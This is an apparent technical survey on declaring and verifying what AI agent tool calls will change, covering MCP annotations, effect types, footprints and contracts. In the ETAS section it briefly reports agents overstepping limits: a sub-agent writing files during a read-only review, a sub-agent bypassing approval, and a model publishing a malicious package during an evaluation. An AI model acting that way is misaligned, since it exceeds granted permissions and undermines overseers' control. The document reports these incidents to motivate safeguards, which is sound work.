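# Declaring and verifying what an AI agent's tool call will change before it runs

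## What a tool call can change and what it means to bound it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. A tool is a named function, such as one that searches a mailbox, books a flight or deletes a file, and a tool call is the agent's request to run that function with given arguments. Many calls only fetch information. Others change something that outlasts the call, and nobody can recall an email that its recipients have read or restore a deleted file without a backup. This raises the question of whether anyone can state what a call will change, and check that statement, before the call runs. The question is much harder because callers usually can't read the tool's code or look into the systems behind it.

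### How a call reaches a tool

The model does not execute tool calls itself. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which an application puts a description of each available tool and its parameters into the model's prompt. The model produces text whose structure shows whether it is an answer for the user or a request for a tool call. The application then decides whether to execute the request. If it does, it appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. Any check made before execution has to happen between the model's request and the application's decision.

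Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host and servers. The host is the application that runs the model, keeps the whole conversation, handles the user's consent and forwards calls. A server offers tools and holds their code, and it may be a process on the user's own machine or a remote service that another company runs. Servers receive only the context they need, so neither the host nor the server has both the tool's code and the conversation that led to the call.

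Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, a host asks a server for its list of tools and gets back a definition of each. The definition contains a name, a description, a schema for the inputs and, optionally, annotations about the tool's behaviour. For a tool that archives log files it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "archive_logs",
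  "description": "Archives old logs",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "dir": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["dir"]
  }
}
```

To call the tool, the host sends its name and arguments, here `archive_logs(dir="/srv/app/tmp")`. The specification recommends showing the user these inputs before sending them to the server. The user would then see a directory path, but not what will happen to the files in it.

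Suppose the server code finds files in `dir` that end in `.log` and have not been modified for thirty days. It writes a compressed copy of each to `/srv/archive`, then deletes the original. On the day of the call, `web-0914.log` and `web-0921.log` qualify. "Archives" describes this fairly, but a reader of the tool's definition could not tell that the originals will be deleted. `archive_logs` is opaque, meaning that its caller sees its name, description and parameters but neither the code nor the systems behind it.

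Tool descriptions that leave out the tool's effects are easy to find. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the 128 functions in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that tests models against simulated services such as a file system, a messaging account and a travel agency. None of the descriptions mentions that calling the function will delete something, send a message or spend money. To find out what the functions did, the researchers had to run each one in the benchmark's simulators and compare the state before and after. They found that 79 functions changed nothing and 49 changed something. Some of the effects would be hard to guess from a function's name. For example, repeating a file copy changes the state again, but repeating a deletion does not, because the second attempt fails harmlessly. These functions come from a benchmark,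 so the results are not a survey of working servers. The simulators let the researchers test calls without doing harm, which the caller of a live server cannot do, but the researchers could still only sample starting states and may have missed changes that occur in rare ones.

An agent may also not know what a call changed after the call ends, as *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) points out. If the server commits a change and the connection drops before the response arrives, the agent sees the same timeout it would see if the server had done nothing. Retrying may duplicate an irreversible change, but not retrying may leave the task undone. A more capable model does not solve this, because the agent never received the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

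### Effects and footprints

Costa and colleagues treat a tool as a function that reads from and writes to a global datastore. In slightly simplified notation:

f(d, a) = (d′, r)

Here d is the state before the call, a the arguments, d′ the state afterwards and r the result returned to the model. An effect is a change the call makes outside r, so it appears as a difference between d and d′. `archive_logs` may return only the text "Archived 2 files", while its effects are two new files in `/srv/archive` and two deletions in `/srv/app/tmp`. The state d must also include the date, because it determines which logs count as old.

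Comparing d with d′ can miss changes that are undone before the step ends. If a tool deletes a file and recreates it, d′ equals d, although the file was briefly gone and another program may have detected that it was missing. Listing every change made along the way is safer. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) does something close to this for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Metere represents each effect of a script as a pair consisting of a kind of access, such as writing a file or contacting the network, and a value, such as the path or the host.

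Somebody also has to decide what d contains. A deletion changes the free space on a disk and a directory's timestamp, but few users would want to hear about either. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) met this problem in *Can You Undo It?*, when they tested whether agents' actions could be reversed. In the small database system SQLite, they had a tool create a table with automatically numbered rows, then dropped the table. An empty internal table used for the numbering remained. Whether the database had been restored depended on whether the leftover table counted, so they specified in advance which parts of the state they would compare.

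Deciding whether an effect is destructive, meaning that nobody can undo it, takes even more judgement. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classifies effects by their consequences. It counts sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gained a message. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, the same researchers used a broader definition, under which a change is destructive if it reaches a third party or nobody can undo it. They asked two people and two language models to apply this definition to the 49 functions that change something, and all four agreed on 38. On three functions the people disagreed with the models, including over whether overwriting a file's content amounts to deleting it. A machine can observe that the content changed, but people have to decide whether to class that change as dangerous.

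The footprint of a call is the set of resources it reads and writes. Its effects are the changes it makes, so a call that only reads a file has a footprint but no effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* defines footprints as patterns over a tool's arguments. For example, a tool that updates a calendar event reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, and a search tool reads `event:*`, meaning any event. Footprints include reads because they help show when calls interfere with each other. If one call reads the logs in `/srv/app/tmp` and another deletes them, the result depends on which runs first.

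### Sound bounds and precise bounds

Let E be the set of effects a call can have. An effect bound B is a set of effects, fixed before execution, that the call is claimed not to exceed. B is sound if it contains every effect the call can have (E ⊆ B), so a single missing effect makes it unsound. B is more precise the less of it lies outside E.

The terms come from program analysis. *In Defense of Soundiness*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, defines a sound analysis as one whose result covers all possible executions of a program, and precision as how well the analysis avoids results that correspond to no execution. Three bounds on the call to `archive_logs` show how a bound can have one property without the other.

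| Stated bound | What it leaves out | What it adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May change anything | Nothing | Every other change imaginable | Sound but useless |
| Creates `web-0914.log.gz` and `web-0921.log.gz` in `/srv/archive` | Both deletions | Nothing | Precise but unsound |
| Creates or overwrites `.gz` files in `/srv/archive`, deletes `.log` files in `/srv/app/tmp`, changes nothing else | Nothing | Changes involving other files of the same kinds | Sound and usefully precise |

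"May change anything" is true of every tool, so it gives a user no reason to treat one call differently from another. Analysts write this bound as ⊤, or "top", and Metere's method uses it for any piece of code that the analyser cannot summarise. The bound that lists only the two new archive files is the more dangerous of the bad ones because it looks exact. It is also roughly what a person would infer from the words "archives old logs". The last bound in the table is an over-approximation, meaning that it is sound but larger than E. It includes some changes that will not happen, such as the deletion of this morning's log. These extra entries do little harm, because a user who reads the bound can still notice the word "deletes".

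Metere states the same preference formally. The analyser computes a set Ê that contains the true set of effects E, and checks that Ê lies inside the set D that the skill's author declared. If both inclusions hold (E ⊆ Ê ⊆ D), the declaration is sound. Metere lets an author declare more than the scripts ever do because the excess is visible and an operator can find it afterwards by comparing the declaration with the record, whereas an undeclared effect gives no such warning.

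A bound of this sort limits what a tool call may change but does not guarantee that the call will change anything. If `archive_logs` crashes on its first line, E is empty and every bound in the table is sound, even though the user has no archive.

### A bound on the tool and a bound on the call

So far E has bounded the effects of one call, with `dir` set to `/srv/app/tmp`. But a server publishes its tool definitions before anyone has chosen arguments, so a bound published with them has to hold for every possible call. Let Δ(a, d) be the effects of running the tool with arguments a from state d. The effects of the tool are the union of Δ(a, d) over all arguments and all states. The effects of one call are the union for a single a over only the states the system might be in when the call runs. This second set is a subset of the first, so a sound bound on the tool is also sound for each call,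 though it is often much too loose for any one of them. For example, the tightest sound fixed list for `archive_logs` has to allow the deletion of `.log` files in any directory the server can write to.

*SEP-1862* (GitHub user SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal to extend the Model Context Protocol (MCP), describes a tool, `manage_files`, that reads or deletes files depending on an argument. Its definition has to carry the warning for the worst case, so the user gets a confirmation dialog even when the agent is only reading. Under the proposal, the host would first send the intended arguments and receive a tool description specific to that operation. The MCP charter for a group on tool annotations, dated April 2026, listed the proposal as a draft and left open whether the protocol should include annotations that change between invocations.

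A bound can also be a template. If the server publishes "deletes `.log` files in `{dir}`", the host can bound a call on its own by filling in the argument. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, an argument that is still unknown during analysis becomes a wildcard, which widens the bound. Waghmare and Sufi instead rate each tool by its broadest effect, then add ordered rules that lower the rating for particular forms of argument. If no rule matches, the broad rating stands.

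Using a call's arguments to narrow the bound can go wrong, because the text of an argument may reveal less than it seems to. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, the keyword for reading, is not sufficient evidence that the query only reads, because it can invoke functions that do other things. Likewise, `/srv/app/tmp` could be a link to another directory, so a bound based on that path would name the wrong place. Checking the current state can tighten the bound further. Someone who lists the directory now can name the two files that will be deleted, but the list is no longer sound if the directory changes before the call runs or a third log turns thirty days old by then.

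### What will change, whether the user wants it, and who vouches for it

A sound and precise bound answers one question, what the call can change. People often expect it to answer two more.

One is whether the user wants the change. Someone who asked the agent to free disk space would want the two deletions by `archive_logs`, but someone who asked for a backup copy would not, even though the effects are identical. Destructive calls are often what the user asked for. In the base category of the Berkeley benchmark, Kovalenko and Redchych found at least one in 322 of 734 reference turns, which are example solutions to users' requests. Their *CAREFUL-Bench* penalizes a model only for destructive calls that go beyond the reference. Wang makes a related distinction, measuring separately whether a run reached the requested state and whether it followed the rules of the task. An agent told to update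 a record only if nobody else has changed it behaves correctly if it stops when it finds a change.

Let W be the set of effects the user would accept. If E ⊆ B and B ⊆ W, then E ⊆ W, and the host can let the call run. If B is too wide, it includes effects outside W even though E does not, and the host has to stop and ask about a harmless call. W is hard to write down, though. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to colleagues. A bound that said only that `send_email` would send an email would have missed this disclosure, which is what mattered to the user.

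The host must also decide whether to believe whoever states the bound. E ⊆ B is a claim about code that the host cannot see, and for an opaque tool the claim often comes from the party that wrote the code. The Model Context Protocol maintainers noted in a March 2026 blog post that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Doshi and colleagues think that a company can probably trust such labels on its own in-house tools, but that an open market of tools will need some further way to establish trust. An honest developer may also state an unsound bound, for example by forgetting that a library writes a cache file. A bound from an untrusted source may still be true, but the host needs evidence for E ⊆ B from somewhere else.

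### Five views on where a bound should come from

One approach is for servers to declare each tool's effects in its interface, where the host reads them along with the tool's name and parameters. Another is to put effects into the types of the program that makes the calls, so that a type checker rejects a program with effects it isn't allowed. A third, from program analysis, is for someone with access to the tool's code to compute an over-approximation of its effects without running it. A fourth, familiar to people who manage servers and cloud infrastructure, is for the software to first produce a plan listing its intended changes, and for a person or a program to inspect the plan before anything happens. The fifth is to restrict what the call can reach, so that an effect outside the bound fails when the tool attempts it.

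## The case for declaring effects in the tool's interface

The developer of `archive_logs` knows that it deletes the original files, but the host about to run it can't determine this from the tool's name and parameters. The simplest remedy is for the developer to declare the deletion in the tool's definition, in a form that a program can act on without interpreting English.

Declaring a tool's effects takes little work. Kovalenko and Redchych put it at one effect label, one flag and one pattern per tool. The host has the declaration before the first call, without running anything. It can then apply one rule, such as "confirm before any destructive call", to a calendar and a shop alike, and to tools that did not exist when its developers wrote the rule. The host doesn't need a list of every dangerous function, which nobody can keep for a hundred servers.

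A declaration also gives other people something to check. Metere's analysis of agent skills compares the effects it computes with those the skill's author declared. An operator who restricts a tool needs a list of what to allow, which a declaration can supply. Someone who finds a deletion in the logs can hold the vendor to its statement that the tool deletes nothing. Declarations therefore make the other approaches to bounding effects easier, even if nobody takes the declarations on trust.

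### Four hints and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had a modest form of effect declaration since its revision of 26 March 2025, which lets a server attach four true-or-false annotations to each tool. MCP's maintainers described the annotations in a March 2026 blog post and gave an example of what a host might do with each.

| Hint | What "true" means | Value if absent | Possible use |
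|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

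An honest author of `archive_logs` would write:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

This gives the user information that "archives old logs" did not, but it doesn't show that the tool deletes files, or where. The value for idempotence is also a simplification, because a true-or-false field can't express that the effect of a second call depends on when it runs. A second call straight after the first changes nothing because no old logs remain, but one the next morning may delete a log that turned thirty days old overnight.

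The defaults are deliberately cautious. A host that follows them assumes that a tool without annotations may modify or destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The tool's effect bound is then "may change anything", which is sound, and every annotation that departs from a default narrows it. If an author forgets to annotate a tool, a host that follows the defaults therefore shows needless confirmation dialogs rather than allowing unannounced deletions.

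### What use is a hint that nobody can trust?

MCP's designers argued about this before they adopted the hints. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered how a host would use the flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, requiring hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and letting each host decide how much weight to give them. The C# library's reference documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position and states that hosts should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

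The cautious defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A host that follows them already assumes that an unannotated tool is destructive, so `destructiveHint: true` from an unknown server adds no information. Only values that relax this assumption add information, and a dishonest server would choose those values.

In March 2026 the maintainers answered that hints are useful where somebody already trusts the server or where a wrong hint does little damage. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can base its policy on annotations, while the same annotations from a random server on the internet are "informational at best". A policy engine can also weigh a hint against other signals. The maintainers then proposed judging future annotation proposals by whether they call for a hint, which informs decisions, or a contract, which enforces them. If an annotation is valuable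 only when it is true, they argued, the proposal calls for a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

The maintainers' own example of a use for `readOnlyHint` is skipping the confirmation dialog. The hint is useful there only if it is true, because if the tool then deletes files, the user has lost the chance to object. Calling it a hint does at least make clear that a host that acts on it bears the risk, because the host has chosen to trust the server and the protocol guarantees nothing.

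The hints have not changed since, and the list of changes published with the revision of 28 July 2026 does not mention tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Five proposals about annotations were open in March, however. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April, set up a group to consider them together, led by one person from GitHub and one from OpenAI. The charter listed four draft proposals for discussion, and the group can only make recommendations.

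Some of the proposals would add little information about what a call changes. The trust and sensitivity proposal, as SamMorrowDrums summarised it in November 2025, would mark results as sensitive, private or possibly malicious and carry those marks through a session. That could help a host keep private data from leaking, but it would not show which files a tool deletes. SEP-1862, the proposal for describing a specific operation before it runs, is the most directly relevant to effects.

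Doshi and colleagues would require every server to tag its tools with at least their capabilities (such as read-only, read-write or execute), the confidentiality of their data and whether their outputs are verified. A host could then block private data from flowing into any tool tagged `external_write`, and ask the user when a tag is `unsure`. The rules can also require an action. In the calendar example, the agent must send one email to every attendee after each change to an event.

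Doshi and colleagues modelled the scheme in Alloy, a specification language whose analyser searches every execution up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found runs that leaked private data into an outside email when the rules were absent, but none when they were applied. With the rules in place, the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. But the model assumes that the labels are accurate, and requiring labels does not stop a dishonest server from supplying false ones. They therefore also discuss limiting agents to trusted vendors, certifying labels and perhaps eventually checking some labels against the tool's code.

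### Effect types and footprints

Four booleans can distinguish at most sixteen kinds of tool, and fewer in practice, because a tool that changes nothing can't be destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office assistant and online shop, to see what a host could do with more information. Every tool in EffectWorld declares one of four effect types, whether it is idempotent, and a footprint. Each effect type has a rule for the agent.

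| Effect type | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it for a value already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless a write came in between |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Complete a task | Read the affected state first |
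| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email, place an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

MCP uses "destructive" differently, as the opposite of "additive". Its maintainers advise tool authors to set `destructiveHint: false` on additive operations. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, so an author could in good faith mark it as non-destructive, and a host might then send the email without warning the user. Under EffectWorld's rules, the user must confirm the same call first.

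Two of the calendar tools show what the footprints add:

```text
find_events    effect: read     reads: event:*
update_event   effect: write    reads: event:{event_id}
                                writes: event:{event_id}
```

Suppose a user wants the budget meeting moved to Thursday. The agent can request `find_events` and `update_event` in one turn, because EffectWorld lets a later call take an argument from an earlier result. Here `event_id` would be "the identifier of the first event that `find_events` returns". The identifier is unknown until the search runs, so the analysis puts a wildcard in its place. The footprint of `update_event` becomes `event:*`, which means the call may change any event in the calendar. Once the search returns event 17, the footprint shrinks to `event:17`. Both bounds are sound, but the user would learn much more from a confirmation dialog based on the narrower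 one.

Footprints also show which calls can interfere with each other. Let R₁ and W₁ be the resources that one call reads and writes, and R₂ and W₂ those of another. The two calls can run in either order if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes:

W₁ ∩ (R₂ ∪ W₂) = ∅ and W₂ ∩ R₁ = ∅

Updates to events 17 and 23 pass this test and can run together. If either identifier is still unknown, its wildcard overlaps with the other event, so the executor runs the calls one after the other. This may waste time but misses no conflict. By the same reasoning, the agent can reuse an earlier search result instead of repeating the search, unless a call such as `update_event` has written to an event since.

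With these declarations, a program can check a whole record of calls without a human or a model to judge it. Kovalenko and Redchych call a record effect-safe if the user confirmed a proposal before every destructive call, the agent never repeated a non-idempotent write, and it read the relevant state before every write. The check is reliable only if the declarations are accurate, and in EffectWorld they wrote the tools and the declarations together. If a commercial calendar emailed all the attendees whenever an event moved, the footprint `event:{event_id}` would be unsound, and the host couldn't tell that from the footprint.

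### Conditions before and after a call

A footprint leaves out when a call makes sense and what should be true after it finishes. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds both, using notation from Hoare logic, a 1969 method for reasoning about programs. A tool's contract has the form {P} t {Q}. The precondition P must hold before the host may call tool t, and the postcondition Q must hold before the host accepts the result. Both refer to S, a table of facts that the host has already verified.

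The fullest example is `ListFiles`, a tool that lists the files in the current directory. In S, `cwd` is the name of that directory and `fs` is the host's record of the file system. The result of the call is r.

```text
P(S):          there is a directory d such that
               d = S[cwd] and d is in S[fs]

Q(S, r):       there are a directory d and a list L such that
               d = S[cwd], L = LookupDir(S[fs], d) and r = L

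Update(S, r):  S plus the entry last_ls = r, of type ListType
```

The host may call the tool only if its record contains the current directory. It accepts the result only if the result equals the recorded listing for that directory, and then stores it under `last_ls`. Read literally, this contract rejects any listing with information that isn't already in the record, so it is better as an illustration of the notation than as a specification to deploy.

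The larger difficulty with effects is that ToolGate checks Q after the tool has run. In another example, a weather service returns a temperature and a condition but not the humidity that Q requires, so the host discards the result and tries the next weather service. This is sensible when the tool only reads data. If the tool had paid an invoice and returned an incomplete receipt, the host would discard the receipt, leave S unchanged and try another tool, which might pay the invoice again.

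Liu and colleagues tested the scheme on MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers. The preconditions stopped 17.6% of attempted calls, and the postconditions rejected the results of another 11.8%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, average success fell from 57.0% to 52.5% without the precondition check and to 46.2% without the postcondition check. Most of the benefit thus came from the postcondition check, which runs after the call and so cannot prevent its effects.

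The notation could still express an effect bound. A postcondition for `archive_logs` could require that every deleted file was a `.log` file in `dir`, that every new or overwritten file is a `.gz` file in `/srv/archive`, and that everything else is unchanged. A host could read this postcondition before the call, but checking it afterwards would require access to the file system, not just the tool's reply.

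### Inferring contracts that nobody has written

Few tools come with a contract like this, and writing contracts by hand for thousands of changing tools is a lot of work. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer them instead. Each contract lists the facts a tool needs, the facts it produces, a risk label and optionally a cost. They tested the models on 100 invented tools whose correct contracts they knew, and varied how much the models could see, from the tool's name alone to documentation and traces, which record the state before and after a call.

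Documentation improved only one half of the contract, the facts a tool needs. Averaged over the models, the F1 score for those facts (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) rose from 0.77 with only the tool's name to 1.00 with the documentation. The score for what the tool produces fell from 0.86 to 0.77. Several models inferred, for example, that a calendar search produces a list of events, when the correct contract listed the identifier needed for the next step. Risk labels were right only about two thirds of the time. Traces helped the strongest models a lot. With both documentation and traces, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.98 on what tools produce, though only 77% of its contracts matched the correct ones exactly.

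The inferred contracts were good enough for Babu and Iyer's purpose, which was to show an agent only the tool it needs next. Agents completed 98.0% of tasks with the inferred contracts and 99.0% with the correct ones, compared with 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools.

It's much weaker evidence that the method can bound effects. What a tool "produces" in this scheme includes outputs such as an identifier, so a high score doesn't show that the method would notice a deletion that the documentation leaves out. Traces also show only what happened during recorded runs. If every recorded run of `archive_logs` fell on a day without old logs, the inferred contract would contain no deletions. A sound bound has to include everything that could happen, so traces alone can't establish one. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that traces may miss rare behaviour, and they want people to review the contracts of tools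 that send, delete or share things.

### What a host needs for retry, undo and staging

Even a complete and truthful list of effects may not be enough when a task takes several calls. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 in parallel. Both calls succeed and do exactly what they should, but the total is over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight it can't return.

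They catalogue eight such anomalies and derive what the tools would have to offer for a host to rule each one out.

| Anomaly | Example | What the host would need |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A payment's confirmation gets lost, so the agent pays again | A way for the tool to recognise a repeated attempt |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes that an unconfirmed payment succeeded | A reliable answer to whether it did |
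| Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund for a payment that never happened | The same answer before it requests the refund |
| Residue | The trip is off but the flight remains | A working undo, or a way to hold the booking back |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before approval, which then fails | A preview, or a provisional version of the action |
| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent then cancels | A record of which effects depend on which |
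| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible edits to one document | Coordination over the shared resource |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who sees the offer, and when |

Trofimov and Novikov then compared these needs with MCP's four hints. Even when servers fill them in, the hints cover only part of the first need and none of the others.

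The hints come closest to giving a host what it needs when it has to retry a call. `idempotentHint: true` means that the host may send a payment again, but it doesn't specify how the server recognises the repeat. If the server only compares arguments, it might also ignore a second payment of the same amount that the user intended. The usual solution is a key that the host creates for each intended payment and sends with every attempt. A tool can accept such a key as an ordinary parameter, but no hint identifies which parameter it is. MCP's own request identifier can't serve as the key, because under the July 2026 revision a host that loses a response must resend the request with a new identifier.

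Instead of retrying a call, the host can find out what happened through the protocol's "tasks" feature, which gives it a handle for checking on a long-running call until the call ends. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the handle can get lost on the way to the host, which leaves the host with no more information than before. Tasks also provide no way to undo a call, and the July revision moved them out of the core protocol into an optional extension.

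For undo, a declaration would have to include the call that reverses the effect, how long that call remains available, and how much it restores. Cancelling the hotel and cancelling the flight are both cancellations, but only one solved the agent's problem. `destructiveHint` has only one bit, which can't encode these differences.

Staging means holding an effect back until the rest of the task is settled. A tool could support staging with a price quote that changes nothing, or with a reservation that expires unless the agent confirms it. With two quotes, the travel agent could have added 900 and 700 before booking anything. A host cannot learn from any of the hints whether a tool supports staging.

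Conflicts between agents are harder to declare on a single tool because they depend on pairs of calls. For example, two increments of a counter can run in either order, although neither is idempotent. EffectWorld's footprints help because calls with separate footprints can't conflict over the resources those footprints name. But comparing footprints would also flag the two increments, even though their overlap is harmless.

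A declaration can report that a tool supports undo or retry keys, but it can't supply them, and some guarantees are out of reach unless the tool itself takes part. Where the support exists, server authors don't have to wait for the protocol. A tool definition has a `_meta` field for custom entries, and the MCP maintainers suggest trying new ideas there first. If the author of `archive_logs` added a preview mode, a retry key and a companion tool that restores the files, a fuller declaration might look like this:

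```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/effects": {
    "reads": ["file:{dir}/*"],
    "writes": ["file:/srv/archive/*.gz"],
    "deletes": ["file:{dir}/*.log"],
    "retryKey": "operation_id",
    "previewFlag": "dry_run",
    "undoTool": "restore_logs"
  }
}
```

A host that supported this entry could fill in `dir` and ask the user whether to delete `.log` files from `/srv/app/tmp`, instead of showing only a directory path. Off-the-shelf hosts ignore keys they don't recognise, so for now such declarations are mainly useful to organisations that run both the host and the server.

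## The case for effect types in the program that calls the tools

A declaration describes one tool, but most tasks take several calls, and some agents now write a short program that makes all of them. The effects of the whole program then have to be worked out. Programming-language researchers have had a method for this, called effect types, since the 1980s. Each function's type lists its possible effects along with its inputs and output, and the compiler combines the effects of everything the program calls. If the combined effects exceed what the program's signature allows, the compiler rejects the program before any tool runs.

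### Effects as part of a type

*Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) gave every expression in a program an effect as well as a type. Lucassen and Gifford designed the system for parallel computers. A compiler can decide which parts of a program can safely run at the same time by using the same test that EffectWorld's footprints provide for tool calls.

In *Types and Effects*, a doctoral thesis that Gifford supervised, Lucassen (1987) explained why the usual ways of estimating effects had failed. They relied on the call graph, a map of which functions call which. Nobody can compute that map exactly in advance for a language where programs can pass functions as values. Lucassen's solution was to have programmers write down effects at certain points in the program, so that the compiler can verify them exactly instead of estimating them.

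Lucassen also needed a way to name what an effect touches. The thesis uses regions, which are named sets of memory locations, because most programs only get memory addresses at run time and two variable names can refer to the same location. An effect might then be "writes to region r". In a program that calls tools, the effects are instead operations such as reading a file or sending an email.

The basic statement of a type-and-effect system is

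e : T ! ε

which means that expression e has type T and at most the effects in the set ε. Because of the "at most", ε is an effect bound. A few rules are enough to compute it for a small program:

| Construct | What the compiler knows | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | e₁ : T₁ ! ε₁ and e₂ : T₂ ! ε₂ | (e₁; e₂) : T₂ ! ε₁ ∪ ε₂ |
| Branch | c : Bool ! ε₀, e₁ : T ! ε₁ and e₂ : T ! ε₂ | (if c then e₁ else e₂) : T ! ε₀ ∪ ε₁ ∪ ε₂ |
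| Call | f has type A →ε B, and a : A ! ε₁ | f(a) : B ! ε₁ ∪ ε |
| Subsumption | e : T ! ε and ε ⊆ ε′ | e : T ! ε′ |

A branch gets the effects of both arms because the compiler generally can't determine which arm will run. The ε on a function's arrow is its latent effect, which occurs only when the program calls the function. A signature must list every effect the code has, and subsumption allows it to list others.

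Consider a program that reads a file and emails it to someone:

```text
1  text = read_file(path)
2  subject = first_line(text)
3  if text is not empty:
4      send_email(to, subject, text)
5  return subject
```

Suppose `read_file` has the latent effect {File.read}, `send_email` has {Mail.send} and `first_line` has none. The compiler computes:

```text
line 1          {File.read}
line 2          {}
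lines 3 and 4   {} ∪ {Mail.send} ∪ {}  =  {Mail.send}
line 5          {}
whole program   {File.read, Mail.send}
```

Suppose the program's signature allows only {File.read}. The compiler accepts the program only if {File.read, Mail.send} ⊆ {File.read}, which is false, so it reports an error. It would report the error even if every file the program read were empty and the program never sent an email, because the bound over-approximates the program's effects.

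The rules also cover functions that take other functions as arguments. A function `for_each(items, f)` has whatever effects `f` has, so its signature needs a variable that stands for them. Such signatures are tedious to write. *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects* says that effect systems failed to spread because of this verbosity, and that Java's checked exceptions were the only effect system a widely used industrial language had adopted. The objection has less force when a model writes the program, because no person has to write the signatures.

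### Effect rows and dry runs in ETAS

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents. ETAS is a programming language in which developers write the agent itself, including its tools and workflows. Effect labels are part of its types, so the compiler can combine them before anything runs. Kovalenko and Redchych's EffectWorld instead keeps the labels in metadata that the model does not see by default, and a verifier applies them to the record of calls.

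Several incidents motivated the design. In one, a user reported giving a read-only code review to a sub-agent of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sub-agent didn't change the repository, but it called an image generator, which saved an unrelated picture elsewhere. In another, a session of the coding agent Goose required approval for sensitive tools, but its sub-agent ran in automatic mode and used such a tool without asking. Tan and colleagues also cite a faulty dry-run flag in the coding tool aider, and an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had been told it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration error left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package to the public Python package index.

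Their main example is a workflow in which an agent reviews a repository and proposes a patch, a person approves it, and the program applies it. Each component has an effect row, which lists the operations that may reach its caller. With the bodies left out, the signatures look roughly like this:

```text
tool   read_source   ![Repo.read]
agent  Reviewer      ![Repo.read]                      rule: ReviewOnly
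flow   apply         ![Approval.request, Repo.apply]   rule: ApprovedApply
```

A flow is a workflow written as a typed function. `Reviewer`'s tool list contains only `read_source`, and the program around the model checks every tool name the model proposes against that list. An image generator that writes files would fail this check. If a developer added it to the list, the compiler would still reject it because `![Repo.read]` doesn't allow writing files. A parent's effect row also includes the effects of any sub-agent it starts.

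ETAS can turn the same workflow into a preview with a handler, a piece of code that intercepts an operation and supplies its own response. The handler `DryRun` intercepts `Repo.apply` and lets the program continue as if the write had happened. If e has the effects ε, and a handler intercepts the operations H and itself has the effects εₕ, the result has the row

(ε \ H) ∪ εₕ

For `apply` under `DryRun`, this removes `Repo.apply` and leaves only `Approval.request`. Nobody has to change `apply` or add a dry-run check before every write.

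*Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026) uses a similar device, a wrapper that intercepts effects and leaves the underlying handler unchanged. It also contains a theorem that methods that shape a model's behaviour through training, such as Constitutional AI, do not guarantee this kind of structural effect safety.

### Why a handled write stays on the record

In an ordinary effect system, a handled operation disappears from the type. The type is accurate, because nothing writes to the repository under `DryRun`, but it hides the attempted write. If a developer adds a write to `Reviewer` and wraps it in `DryRun`, the row is still `![Repo.read]`, so a check of rows alone would accept a reviewer that attempts to change the code it reviews.

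ETAS therefore also records in the type an ordered summary of every operation the code may request, including those a handler intercepts. `ReviewOnly` applies to this summary and allows only model queries and reads, so the compiler rejects the altered reviewer. For the same reason, the approval rule applies to both a preview and the real run, which makes the preview a more faithful test.

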